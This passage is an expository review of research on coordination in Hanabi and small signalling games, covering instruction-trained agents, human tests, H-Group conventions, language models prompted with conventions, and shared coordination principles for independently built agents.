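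### Ten people, three games each

For the human test, Hu and Sadigh asked 10 people to play one game with each of three agents, in random order. One was the uninstructed Q-learning agent, and the other two were the colour and rank InstructQ agents. Each person read the instruction for one of the InstructQ agents, either colour or rank, before playing with it, and played with the other without seeing its instruction.

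| Agent | Average score ± standard error | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| Uninstructed | 9.80 ± 3.35 | 5 of 10 |
| Instructed, instruction not shown | 7.80 ± 3.23 | 6 of 10 |
| Instructed, instruction shown | 18.70 ± 2.18 | 1 of 10 |

A team that lost its third life scored zero. In finished games alone, the averages were 19.6, 19.5 and 20.8, so nearly all of the benefit came from avoiding lost games. The earlier test of other-play counted the cards stacked before a loss, so its scores are not comparable with these.

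A moderate rate of misunderstanding is enough to lose many games. At the 14.4 percent failure rate that Fukushima and colleagues found for people with the best AI partner, the third failure, which ends the game, would come after about 21 plays on average. At the 34.4 percent rate with the worst partner, it would come after about nine, before a team could build a good score.

The sample is small. Reading the instruction was associated with a gain of 10.9 points, about 2.8 times the standard error if the two sets of games are treated as independent. The difference in losses is weaker evidence of a real effect and could plausibly be chance. A standard test that compares each person's two games with instructed agents would give a p-value of 0.06 or 0.13, depending on whether the one person who lost after reading the instruction also lost without it.

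The order of play could also have exaggerated the benefit. Someone who had just read that rank hints mean "play" would next be paired with a colour agent without being told its strategy, and might wrongly apply the same rule. Random ordering spreads this problem across participants but does not remove it.

After the games with the instruction, participants gave an average of 6.00 out of 7 for whether the agent followed it and 6.20 for whether it helped them. They also found the agents easier to understand, more predictable and more trustworthy after seeing the instruction. These ratings are useful alongside the scores because *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) found that a team's final score in Hanabi only weakly predicted how much people liked their AI partner.

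### The missing condition

The study varied both how the agent was trained and what the person knew about it, but it tested only three of the four combinations:

| | Person read a description | Person read nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trained on an instruction | 18.70 | 7.80 |
| Agent trained without one | not tested | 9.80 |

When people were given nothing to read, the agents trained on an instruction scored 2 points lower than the uninstructed one. The standard error of that difference is about 4.7, so the true effect could be sizeable in either direction. The clearest gain came from telling people the strategy of an agent that had already been trained.

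Hu and Sadigh's data support their conclusion that people coordinate much better with the agents when they know the instructions used in training. But the comparison between 18.70 and 9.80 does not show that training on an instruction is better than ordinary training, because the people who scored 18.70 had also read a description of their partner. A description of the uninstructed agent might have raised its score to 18.70 too, in which case training on an instruction would have added nothing for informed partners. If the description had left that score at 9.80, the improvement would have depended on the training.

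Hu and Sadigh's theory predicts an outcome closer to the second, because instructRL gives the agent a policy that is easy to sum up in words. An agent that mixes two types of hint seems harder to describe, but their analysis partly does so. It found that the uninstructed agent uses both colour and rank hints to mark playable cards, and that it favours the newest card. Telling people this in two sentences might have prevented many of the five losses.

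There is good evidence from other tasks that describing an AI to people can help them work with it, even when the AI stays the same. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) reports studies with 225 people in three domains. Reading how well a model performed on particular groups of cases helped participants correct its failures and rely on it where it was more accurate.

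However, the benefit can depend on the reader's skill. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, had 30 people build a house in Minecraft with a computer teammate. The teammate's program stayed the same, but in each round people saw either no explanation, a short phrase about its current decision, or its full decision tree. The 13 less skilled players finished faster with the short phrase than with no explanation, but the decision tree did not help them. The 17 more skilled players were slower with explanations. Paleja and colleagues suggest that these players could already work with the teammate and that reading the display distracted them. An instruction read before a game of Hanabi should be less distracting, but its value could still vary with experience.

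To fill the gap, a researcher would test both kinds of agent with and without a description. The descriptions should be equally long and written in the same way. For example, a writer could describe each agent after watching recordings of its games, without knowing how it had been trained. Comparing the writer's description of an instructed agent with its original instruction would also show whether the original had any advantage.

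A language model could write the descriptions instead. In *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck* (Srivastava, Colas and colleagues, 2024), a language model compares an agent's high-scoring and low-scoring games and writes a rule that explains the difference. The method then trains the agent further, using the rule as an instructRL instruction. For the missing condition, a researcher would use only the first step, because further training would change the agent being described.

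Such rules can help people. Srivastava and colleagues asked 50 students to solve a maze in which the colours of some cells indicated the right direction. Students who had read a rule learned by an agent in a similar maze needed fewer steps than those who had seen a picture of all of that agent's route choices, or nothing. The picture contained many details that applied only to the agent's maze.

Each participant should play with only one agent, so that nobody carries one agent's strategy over to another. Some participants should also receive the wrong description, such as the colour instruction when paired with a rank agent. If they did as well as participants with the right description, the benefit would come from something other than the stated convention, such as greater confidence. The colour and rank results should be reported separately, since many players probably already favour colour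 hints.

The study would need more than 10 people. If scores varied as much as in Hu and Sadigh's test, it would need about 50 people in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point difference. Larger tests of Hanabi agents are feasible, since Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran two large experiments with people in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, one of which had experts play repeatedly with the same two agents. Repeated games would also show how quickly people work out a strategy that nobody has explained to them, and so how long the advantage of reading it lasts.

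### Simpler wording and wrong answers

Hu and Sadigh also tested how much the training depended on careful wording. The original instructions put key words such as "color" and "play" in quotation marks. Without the quotation marks, the language model made one mistake in 3,852 answers for each instruction. In one of these mistakes, the model approved playing the card at position D after the partner had pointed out a blue card at position E.

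A shorter version replaced the examples of what else a partner might do with the word "otherwise". With it, the model made 113 mistakes on the colour instruction and 110 on the rank instruction, about 3 percent of the answers. Nearly all the colour mistakes followed a rank hint. For instance, the model approved playing a card that the partner had just identified as a 2, although the instruction mentioned playing cards only after colour hints.

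The agents trained with these flawed priors were almost indistinguishable from the originals. Two colour agents from different runs averaged 23.80 when both had trained with the original wording, and 23.75 when one had trained with the shorter version. For rank agents, the scores were 23.77 and 23.71. Cross-play scores can understate differences between such closely related agents, since even the uninstructed agent scored above 21 with them. But a loss of 0.05 or 0.06 points is small even compared with the uninstructed agent's shortfall.

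In a harsher test, Hu and Sadigh flipped randomly chosen values in the prior between 0 and 1. Cross-play scores with the original agents did not fall noticeably until 10 to 15 percent of the values were wrong. Beyond that, the rank agents' scores fell sooner than the colour agents'. Random errors are probably tolerable because they do not all favour the same alternative convention, and because the reward can outweigh a small bonus for a bad move.

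The rank strategy may also rely more on the prior than the colour strategy does. Fukushima and Puphal found that, at the fifth level of Off-Belief Learning, plays right after a colour hint exceeded the literal prediction by 40 points, compared with 12 points after a rank hint. Training from a first level without conventions therefore seems to favour colour even without instruction. This is only a possible explanation, because Hu and Sadigh's agents used a different training method after that first level.

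An agent that tolerates scattered errors in its instructions can still be slowed by an instruction that is consistently wrong for its partner. In Say-Select, Srivastava and colleagues fixed Alice's strategy to an arbitrary code, in which saying 1 might refer to ball 3. Bob was still instructed to choose the number he heard. He eventually learned Alice's code, but more slowly than an agent with no instruction, and a larger λ slowed him further.

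### Adding the instruction after training

Retraining an agent for every new partner would take a lot of computation, so Hu and Sadigh tried to adapt the Q-learning agent they had already trained without instructions to play with the colour and rank agents. They left its learned Q values unchanged and added λ log p to them only when it chose a move, where p is the prior from its new partner's instruction.

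The best setting of λ raised the average score from 21.13 to 21.30 with the rank agents and from 21.86 to 22.04 with the colour agents. Agents trained on the same instruction average about 23.8 together, so the adjustment closed less than a tenth of the gap. The standard errors were around 0.1, and Hu and Sadigh tried several values of λ, so these small gains could be partly luck. The agent's score with a copy of itself fell steadily as λ increased.

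The adjustment failed because it changed which actions the agent preferred but not its Q values, which estimate how the rest of the game will go if both players keep their old habits. Suppose a colour agent gives a rank hint to protect a card. The uninstructed agent is used to rank hints that mark playable cards, so it might value playing the card at 18.5 and giving a colour hint at 18.0. The colour prior favours the hint, but a bonus of 0.15 is too small to change the agent's choice. A bonus of 0.6 would change it, but would also make the agent give a colour hint in many other situations where it had correctly favoured another action by the same half point.

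Even when the bonus leads the agent to give a colour hint, the prior does not specify which colour. The agent still chooses the colour using its old Q values, which reflect a partner who responds in the old way. During training, however, the agent sees how its partner responds to each hint and revises its Q values.

The people in Hu and Sadigh's test also played with an already trained agent without practising with it first, yet they averaged about 11 points more after reading the instruction. They had more room to improve, since they were losing whole games to misunderstandings. But a person who reads that colour hints mean "play" can also infer that rank hints probably serve another purpose, and can choose their own hints accordingly. Adding the same bonus to every approved move gives the agent no way to make that inference.

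## Language models given a community's written conventions in the prompt

A language model that plays Hanabi itself, instead of supplying a prior for another agent, can reread its instruction on every turn and reason about what follows from it. The instruction can also be much longer, such as the long set of conventions that Hanabi players had already written for each other.

### A shared way to read hints

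The H-Group is a community of Hanabi players who agree on a set of conventions before each game. As the list grew, they documented it on a public website, where other players can copy as much of it as they like. The H-Group's *Intro & Warning* notes that the group still changes old conventions and adds new ones, and it advises beginners to read a shorter guide instead of the full reference.

In that guide, H-Group calls a hint a "clue". The "chop" is a player's oldest card that no clue has touched. A player with nothing better to do discards the chop, so everyone knows which card would go next. A "save clue" keeps a player from discarding that card, while a "play clue" signals that a card can go on a stack.

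A hint often touches several cards, but players read it as a message about only one, called the focus. In H-Group's *Summary / Cheat Sheet*, the focus is the chop if the hint touches it. Otherwise, it is the leftmost touched card that had no hint before, which is the newest such card because new cards enter on the left. A save clue is allowed only on the chop. The other touched cards should eventually be useful too, because players avoid hinting at cards the team will never play.

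Suppose Ann holds cards A to E, from newest to oldest, and has received no hints. Her chop is E. If Ben says "red" and touches B and D, she should play B. If he touches B and E, the focus is E, and she has to look at the stacks and the discard pile to decide whether he wants her to play it or keep it.

These rules would have helped with the green 4 that Ann wrongly played. If the card had not been on her chop, Ben would not have hinted at it, because the hint would have meant "play". If it had been on her chop, the hint "green" would still have been ambiguous, since it could have meant a playable green 2 or the last green 4. But Ben could have said "4" instead, and Ann would have known to keep the card if no stack was close to needing a 4.

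In Hu and Sadigh's instructions, colour and rank hints had fixed purposes. In the H-Group's system, a hint's meaning depends largely on the card's position in the hand, which changes as the game goes on.

A hint can even get someone to play a card that it didn't touch, which players call a finesse. Suppose Ben, Ann and Cara take turns in that order and the red stack stands at 1. Ben gives Cara a play clue on a red 3, which she can't play yet. Ann sees no hinted red 2, so she concludes that she must be holding it and plays her newest unhinted card.

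### Test partners made from human games

In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built programs to stand in for human partners, because tests with people are expensive and hard to repeat. They collected 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live, all played with H-Group conventions. The human teams averaged about 23 points.

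The researchers first trained networks to predict a player's next move from everything that player had seen. These networks played badly in unfamiliar positions. When paired with copies of themselves, the two-player versions scored zero in 11 to 18 percent of games and the three-player versions in 66 to 76 percent.

The researchers then improved the imitators through self-play, with a KL penalty for departing from the original imitator's choices, similar to the one in InstructPPO. The final partners scored zero in fewer than 0.4 percent of games. They averaged about 22.8 points in two-player games and 21 in three-player games.

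The partners also still played much like people. In two-player games held back from training, their top choice matched the human's actual move 63 percent of the time, a few percentage points below the imitators' rate. In a separate experiment without the penalty, the figure dropped to 33 percent, and the resulting agent played well with itself but badly with the imitator.

Dizdarević and colleagues checked one game move by move and found that the partners followed the conventions in 88 percent of moves. One of them ignored a play clue on its blue 3 three times. The researchers call games with real people the ultimate validation and leave them for future work. For now, a good score shows that an agent can play with programs that resemble H-Group players.

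The researchers keep these partners on a server to stop developers from tailoring agents to them. Developers must register an evaluation in advance and get one run of 1,000 games in each setting. They can train on a public set of only 3,079 human games.

### DeepSeek-R1 with and without the conventions

Dizdarević and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, without training it on Hanabi. On each turn, its prompt contained the rules, the current position and the possible actions. A second version of the prompt added a few pages on the H-Group's basic conventions, including the finesse.

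| Agent playing with the human-like partners | Two players: mean | Two players: median | Three players: mean | Three players: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, fourth level | 21.04 | 22 | not tested | not tested |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 19 | 12.87 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with conventions | 9.91 | 0 | 14.62 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 without conventions | 5.43 | 0 | 14.38 | 18 |

The DeepSeek-R1 results come from 100 games and the others from 1,000. Lost games count as zero, so a median of 0 means at least half of the two-player games ended in a loss.

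DeepSeek-R1 averaged 9.91 with the conventions, even though it scored zero in at least half of its games. It must therefore have done well in the games it survived, averaging at least 19.8 out of a possible 25. Because no game can score more than 25, it must have survived 40 to 50 percent of its games to reach the overall average.

Without the conventions, the same reasoning gives a survival rate between 22 and 50 percent. If the surviving games also averaged about 20 points, the rate was about 27 percent. In that case, the conventions helped mainly by preventing losses, as the instruction did for the people in Hu and Sadigh's test.

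The gain of 4.5 points with two players is probably real, since it is roughly three standard errors if each mean comes from 100 games and the scores were split between zero and about 20. The gain of 0.24 points with three players is far too small to distinguish from chance. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest three-player mean of the methods tested, but that comparison left out Off-Belief Learning because the researchers had no trained three-player version.

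The Off-Belief agent used neither human games nor written conventions, yet in two-player games it scored more than twice as much as DeepSeek-R1 did with the conventions. A written description of how the partners play evidently did not make up for not having learned to play well.

### Why a model might misapply a rule it has read

The scores do not show which mistakes DeepSeek-R1 made, but it may have made only a few. If a team attempts 25 plays and each has an independent 11 percent chance of failing, the team will lose its third life in about 53 percent of games. A player could therefore read most hints correctly and still have a median score of 0.

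To interpret a hint, the player has to find the chop, identify which of the touched cards are new, pick the focus, and compare it with the stacks and the discard pile to tell a play clue from a save clue. A model can make a mistake at any of these steps even if it can reproduce every rule.

The model also has to remember what the hand looked like when the hint arrived. H-Group's beginner's guide tells players to write a note after every clue. DeepSeek-R1's prompt listed the hints on each card and its teammates' latest actions, but not earlier turns or the model's own conclusions. If Ben had saved a 4 on the chop several turns ago, the prompt would still have shown that the card was a 4, but not that he had wanted it kept.

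Some conventions also override others, so a player who knows only the usual rule can play the wrong card. When a hint points out several 1s, players normally play newly drawn 1s before those from the starting hand. In an example from H-Group's *Part 1*, however, one of the 1s is on Alice's chop, so she plays that one before the newly drawn one.

The partners can cause misunderstandings too. The people they imitate combine many techniques and adapt them during a game, but the prompt covered only the basics. Chen (2023) writes from experience in *the depth of hanabi* that players can't follow conventions too rigidly in harder variants. H-Group's *learning path* says that becoming an expert takes many practice games and "countless mistakes". DeepSeek-R1 had no practice with these partners before the test.

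The rules printed in the study also mistakenly give the team 3 hint tokens and 8 lives, instead of 8 hint tokens and 3 lives. If the actual prompts contained this error, it probably did little harm, because the position shown on each turn included the current counts.

### Help with keeping track

If remembering past hints is part of the difficulty, a prompt that does more of this work should help. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* tested 17 language models with different amounts of support. Each team consisted of copies of one model, and each model played 10 games at every team size from two to five. The researchers named their three prompts after characters from the Sherlock Holmes stories:

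- Watson gives the position and what the hints have directly revealed about each card.
- Sherlock adds a list of the colours and ranks each card could still have, general strategy advice, and an instruction to calculate probabilities before moving.
- Mycroft leaves the deductions to the model, which writes notes on each turn and receives them on its next one.

Most reasoning models did better with Sherlock than with Watson. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-3-mini gained about 2.7 points on average, though o4-mini gained only 0.6. Grok-3-mini reached 18.0 with three players, the best score at that team size. But Sherlock's longer prompt hurt every non-reasoning model except one, even though the added text was correct and relevant. Claude Sonnet 3.7 lost 4.1 points on average and the GPT-4.1 models lost 2.4.

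o3 scored about 1.2 points lower with Mycroft than with Sherlock, Grok-3-mini about 2.1 lower, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 3.7 lower. Keeping their own notes reduced the models' scores, but it can't be their only difficulty, because they scored below strong human players even when the deductions were done for them.

Models given the same prompt also played differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro took risks until it had lost two lives and then became cautious, while Grok-3-mini consistently avoided losing lives. Such differences could be a problem when different models have to play together.

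The study's mixed teams showed no sign of such a problem. With the Mycroft prompt, teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3 and teams of Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9. Teams in which one player was Grok-3-mini and the rest were o4-mini scored in between. Unlike separately trained self-play agents, these models may rely mostly on the literal content of hints and so have few private conventions that could clash. The researchers tested only one pair of models and call the evidence preliminary.

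The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on positions in which another language model had rated the possible moves. This raised its score with the Sherlock prompt by 7.5 points, from about 5 to about 12, roughly 3 points below o4-mini's score.

All the language models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably score higher.

### Two ways to score a lost game

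With the Watson prompt, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.2 points in two-player games in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*. This score is not comparable with its 5.43 in the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, where it played with a program that imitates people instead of a copy of itself. Scoring also differs when a team loses its last life. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* counts the cards stacked before then, while the challenge gives the team zero.

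The choice can matter a great deal. Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, and Fukushima and colleagues both report scores for the same games under both rules:

| Games | A loss scores zero | Cards stacked before a loss count |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, short prompt | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| o3-mini, short prompt | 7.66 | 9.0 |
| Pairs of people | 18.5 | 20.3 |
| People with rule-based AI partners | 7.2 | 12.1 |
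| Pairs of rule-based AI agents | 10.7 | 11.7 |

People with AI partners scored 3.5 points lower than pairs of AI agents if a lost game counts as zero, but 0.4 points higher if the cards stacked before the loss still count.

Even studies that use the same scoring rule can report different results. An earlier benchmark, SPIN-Bench, also counted the stacked cards but reported only 6 points for DeepSeek-R1 with two players. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* notes that SPIN-Bench did not publish the number of games or the random seeds, which makes the difference hard to explain.

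### An agent trained on text descriptions

Sudhakar and colleagues use language to help an agent handle any number of players, not to instruct it. Their agent, R3D2, reads text that describes the game but contains no advice about how to play.

Most Hanabi agents receive the position as a long string of ones and zeros and choose from a fixed list of actions. Adding a player rearranges the string and lengthens the list, so an agent trained for two players can't join a four-player game without modification. When the position is described in text, an extra player only adds another hand to the description. The actions are also short phrases, such as "reveal blue 2" for telling player 2 about blue cards.

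R3D2 uses two small language models, one for the position and one for the action. The design it builds on estimates the value of action a in position s as

Q(s, a) = f(s) · g(a)

where f and g turn the two texts into lists of numbers, and the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The network scores one action at a time, so the number of actions can vary. R3D2 replaces the final sum with further network layers and adds a memory of earlier turns.

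The researchers trained R3D2 with ordinary self-play, a method that had produced many incompatible agents. In two-player games, separately trained copies still scored about 23.7 together, the same as each scored when paired with itself. The researchers suggest that text makes the game's symmetries easier to learn, because swapping two colours changes only a few words. Describing both the position and the actions in text helped more than describing only the position.

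R3D2 agents trained for one number of players could also join teams trained for another, and those trained on games with more players generally transferred better. A version trained on all four team sizes at once did nearly as well as the specialised ones, with the same amount of training.

R3D2's results with other kinds of agents are weaker than the abstract implies. It averaged about 11 points with Off-Belief agents, 7 with other-play agents and 6.5 with ordinary self-play agents. Off-Belief agents averaged only about 4 with the last two, so R3D2 is more flexible by that comparison. But the self-play and other-play agents averaged about 15 with each other. R3D2 seems to have learned a style of play that its own training produces reliably, which is useful for zero-shot coordination but doesn't solve ad hoc teamwork.

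R3D2 needs no hand-written instructions, which Sudhakar and colleagues present as an advantage over instructRL. This saves work, but a person cannot tell R3D2 to use colour hints in a particular way.

### What the literal messages leave out

Fukushima and colleagues define the convention gap as the failure rate predicted from visible cards and literal hints alone, minus the actual failure rate. In their example, hints have established that a card is red or blue and that its rank is between 2 and 5. The red stack stands at 1 and the blue stack at 3. After the player rules out the copies already accounted for, including every blue 3, eight equally likely cards remain: one each of red 2, red 3, red 4, red 5, blue 2 and blue 5, and two copies of blue 4. Only the red 2 and the two blue 4s fit a stack, so the chance of failure is 5/8, or 62.5 percent. If players in such positions failed only 10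 percent of the time, the gap would be 52.5 percentage points.

| Who played the cards | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with human partners | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with AI partners | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| AI agents with AI partners | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

The human pairs, who came from hanab.live, took many risks that would have been reckless if hints had meant only what they literally said. On the same turns, the card predicted to be safest from the literal hints would have failed 15.6 percent of the time, about three times as often as the card they played. This points to a weakness in prompts like Sherlock. A model that calculates probabilities from the listed possibilities will get the wrong answer unless it also considers why its partner gave the hint.

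The difference is especially clear for cards that no hint had touched, like the one Ann plays in a finesse. Human pairs played such cards only 5 percent of the time. The literal prediction was that 68.5 percent of these plays would fail, but only 22.3 percent did. When people played untouched cards with AI partners, 84.3 percent failed, against a prediction of 72.2 percent. Some of these people may have inferred a message their partner had not intended, though others may have been gambling.

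Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only the record of the game, and the partner's choices reveal nothing beyond their literal content. A lasting gap therefore shows that at least one of these conditions is false, but not which one. On hanab.live, for example, players might have used information from outside the game record, such as a chat. Even if the partner's choices did carry extra information, the gap doesn't measure how much or show that the two players shared a convention.

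A gap near zero is just as hard to interpret. The AI pairs were simple rule-based programs, not language models, and literal information alone guaranteed the success of 81.7 percent of their plays. An agent that makes only such plays has a gap of zero, however informative its partner's hints are. Positive and negative gaps in different situations can also cancel out.

A larger gap also does not mean better play. One of the AI agents that played with people had a gap of 16.9 points on its own plays and failed 15.4 percent of the time. Another played a card almost only when it was certain, so it had a gap of zero and almost never failed.

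The measure is more informative when researchers separate its two parts. From the first to the fifth level of Off-Belief Learning, the predicted failure rate rose from 7.8 to 24.1 percent, while the actual rate fell from 6.3 to 2.4 percent. The higher-level agents took what looked like greater risks but failed less often. The same comparison would be useful for DeepSeek-R1's games with and without the H-Group's text. If the model had learned to read hints as its partners intended, it should have played cards that looked riskier without failing more often.

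## A short text of coordination principles shared by independently built agents

The H-Group could write detailed conventions because its members all play the same game. Developers can't do that when their agents will meet in situations nobody has listed, but they could agree on a few general principles and put the same text in every agent's prompt. Hayler and colleagues call such a text a coordination-friendly definition. They wrote one version themselves, found another with an automated search, and tested both on small games that each isolate one difficulty.

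### Agents that choose moves and agents that write programs

The researchers built two kinds of agent from language models. A text agent reads the rules, its role and the history of the game, and answers with a single action. It needs a new prompt on every turn, and the researchers could learn its policy only by putting it in the same position many times and counting how often it chose each action.

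A code agent reads only the rules and writes a Python program that plays both roles, Alice and Bob, without the language model. Asking the same model again produces another program, much as a new training run produces another self-play agent, so the researchers could pair Alice from one program with Bob from another.

Neither kind of agent practises before it plays, but the agents were told in their prompts that the partner would be built independently and that they should aim for a high score with such partners.

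### When a signal is worth the risk

In the cat and dog game, Bob wins 10 points if he names the animal that only Alice can see, and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can use the light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove the wall, or end the game and receive 1 point. Bob can also end the game, and receives 0.5 points if he does.

Let q be the probability that Bob reads the light the way Alice means it. If Bob always guesses, signalling earns on average

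10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10

Removing the wall lets Bob see the animal, so it earns −5 + 10 = 5 every time. Signalling is better only if 20q − 10 > 5, which means q > 0.75. Strangers with no reason to prefer either code have q = 0.5 and would average 0, which is less than Alice could get by ending the game immediately.

Bob's threshold is much lower. If Alice has left the wall standing, he can't see the animal, and guessing beats his 0.5 points once q exceeds 0.525. Bob is therefore right to guess even when he only slightly favours one reading, so avoiding the risk is mostly up to Alice.

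### Opposite conventions that both seemed natural

In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini wrote that neither code was inherently better and that removing the wall would guarantee 5 points. It still chose the light, because taking an action usually stands for the first option, so "on" meant cat. GPT-5.2 wrote that the natural convention was "light on = dog", because a light is an active warning, and it never considered ending the game.

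Gemini 3 Pro used the same code consistently, so it did well with a copy of itself. Grok 4.1 Fast, Qwen3-Max-Thinking and Ministral had no such code. When the researchers prompted each model 100 times from the same position, these three switched the light on for both animals, so the light gave Bob no information. Grok averaged −0.75 points with a copy of itself, with a standard error of 0.99, which is no better than guessing. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played as strangers should, removing the wall as Alice and, as Bob, ending the game if they saw only a light.

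Even that good play depended on the wording. The researchers renamed the signals from "on" and "off" to "red" and "blue", and separately translated the game into German, without changing the payoffs. With "red" and "blue", the GPT models removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo did so less often. Qwen3-14B ended the game more often as Alice, and even more often in the German version.

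The researchers also told the models that they were playing with an identical copy. A model with a stable sense of what is natural could have used this to earn 10 points every time. But the extra sentence made GPT-5.2 act as if it shared a code with its copy when it had none. It removed the wall in about 5 percent of cases, down from about 75 percent, and turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw.

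Hayler and colleagues attribute the failures to weak reasoning about the partner and to not noticing that no convention exists, and say that their experiments can't separate the two. Gemini's reasoning suggests a third problem. The model identified the choice as arbitrary but still signalled, to avoid losing the 5 points.

### More reasoning has mixed effects

Allowing a model to reason for longer might be expected to help. The table shows how often three newer models removed the wall as Alice:

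| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

Claude Opus 5 improved greatly, but GPT-5.6 Sol stayed far below the older GPT-5.2 at every setting. Among the smaller models, GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 at low effort to 0.86 at high effort. The researchers found that longer reasoning made small models more likely to invent a convention and assume the partner would share it. They report the same pattern for Grok 4.1 Fast, but its scores of 1.20, −0.75 and 0.41 are too close together to show a trend, given standard errors of about 1.

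### Alphabetical order and red arrows

Code agents most often based their conventions on the order of words in a list or in the alphabet. In Cat and Dog, some programs put cat before dog and on before off, so turning the light on meant cat. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so turning it on meant dog. Pairs of programs written by different models averaged −0.51 points. Claude Opus 4.5's programs averaged 9.17 when one program played both roles, but −7.50 when two different programs by that model played them.

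The same habit worked very well in another game. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, each player holds one of two cards, and the first player's move can reveal their card. Move B reveals nothing and earns a safe 8 points. Using moves A and C as a code for the cards is worth 10, but either move could stand for either card. Nearly all the programs written by five models matched A with card 1 and C with card 2, and the average score across models was 9.53. Methods that ignore labels, such as other-play, would have scored 8.

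Labels and payoffs can also favour different choices. The researchers offered agents a choice between a lever that paid 1.01 points, slightly more than the rest, and a lever marked with a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro's programs always chose the higher payoff, and all six of Claude Opus 4.5's chose the arrow. Either choice is reasonable, but the two models' programs fail to coordinate when paired with each other.

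Text agents made better use of meaning than code agents in Hint-Guess, a game in which one player shows a card from their own hand to point to a card in the partner's hand, and sometimes no card matches. Text agents from four companies gave the hint a person would give in every game in three test situations, and in 94 percent of games in a fourth, the hardest. They matched the average score of human players without any shared text. Code agents did poorly because they sorted the cards and matched them by their positions in the two lists.

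### Two versions of the definition

Under the hand-written definition, an agent must reject any action that assumes an arbitrary convention. The agent checks whether a different but equivalent signalling convention could replace the one assumed and, if the players are in symmetric positions, whether they could swap roles. According to a note, most actions rely on some convention, so the agent has to judge whether the convention is arbitrary or essential.

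In Cat and Dog, "on means dog" would work just as well as "on means cat", so the signal fails the test. Removing the wall passes because Bob only has to name the animal he can see. Other-play needs a list of the game's symmetries, but with this method the language model has to find them itself.

To find the other version, the researchers ran an evolutionary search on the game Cat and Dog and on a bridge-crossing game called Brittle Bridge. Grok 4.1 Fast wrote programs for both games without seeing any definition. A language model then served as a critic, checking each program against a candidate definition and rewriting it if it broke the rules, up to four times. The candidate's score was the average reward when the revised programs played with one another.

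The search began with five candidates. In each of 20 rounds, GPT-5.4 revised one of the best so far by adding, removing or rewording a point, or sometimes started afresh. The new candidate had to beat the old one on a single game before the search tested it on both. The search then kept it unless another candidate was at least as good on both games and better on one. The researchers had tried showing GPT-5.4 examples of failed coordination, but this often produced rules that fitted only those cases. Asking for several different proposals and picking one at random worked better.

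The winning text was a single sentence, about a third as long as the hand-written text. It recommends actions that would make sense to a partner under several plausible interpretations, and warns against actions that work only if the partner infers "one specific unstated rationale".

The search for the sentence used only programs written by Grok, but the sentence also helped Grok when it acted as a text agent, more than the hand-written version did. With the sentence, programs written by different models scored modestly higher together, but separate programs written by the same model did not, except for Grok's. The transfer was limited, but finding the sentence with text agents directly would have cost about a hundred times as much.

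### Gains and costs

The researchers tested the hand-written text most thoroughly. The table shows self-play scores, from text agents paired with copies of themselves. The failure rate is the share of games that ended at or below a score the researchers set for each game.

| Game | Model | Score without text | Score with text | Failure rate without | Failure rate with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.75 | 5.00 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
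| Cat and Dog | GPT-5.2 | 4.50 | 5.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Repeated signalling | Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.80 | 50.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Repeated signalling | GPT-5.2 | 82.71 | 50.00 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Brittle Bridge | Grok 4.1 Fast | −149.69 | −15.86 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Brittle Bridge | GPT-5.2 | −13.00 | −13.72 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Across nine games, the text lowered the failure rate in six for Grok and in five for GPT-5.2.

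The best evidence on unfamiliar partners comes from Cat and Dog, where the researchers paired Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 with each other and with themselves. All 16 pairings scored exactly 5.00 with the text, compared with an average of 3.3 without it.

This result may be weak evidence on whether developers need to share the text. If Alice removes the wall, Bob can name the animal in front of him without a convention. The text would probably have worked equally well in Alice's prompt alone, but the researchers did not test that.

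In a comparison with worked examples, the agents read a good playthrough of each of three other games instead of the principles. In one of those games, a safe move was best. The pairings then averaged 4.3. Each pairing played only five games, but the reported averages and standard errors imply 12 wrong guesses in 80 games without help, six with the examples and none with the text. An agent reading examples has to work out the principle for itself, and these examples didn't all support the same one, since in one of them the players successfully built up a convention.

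The text can lead agents to score well below what is possible, as it did in repeated signalling. This game is like Cat and Dog, but it lasts ten rounds and the players learn the right answer after each one, so they can work out a code as they go and earn close to 100 points. With the text, the agents chose the safe option in every round and earned 50.

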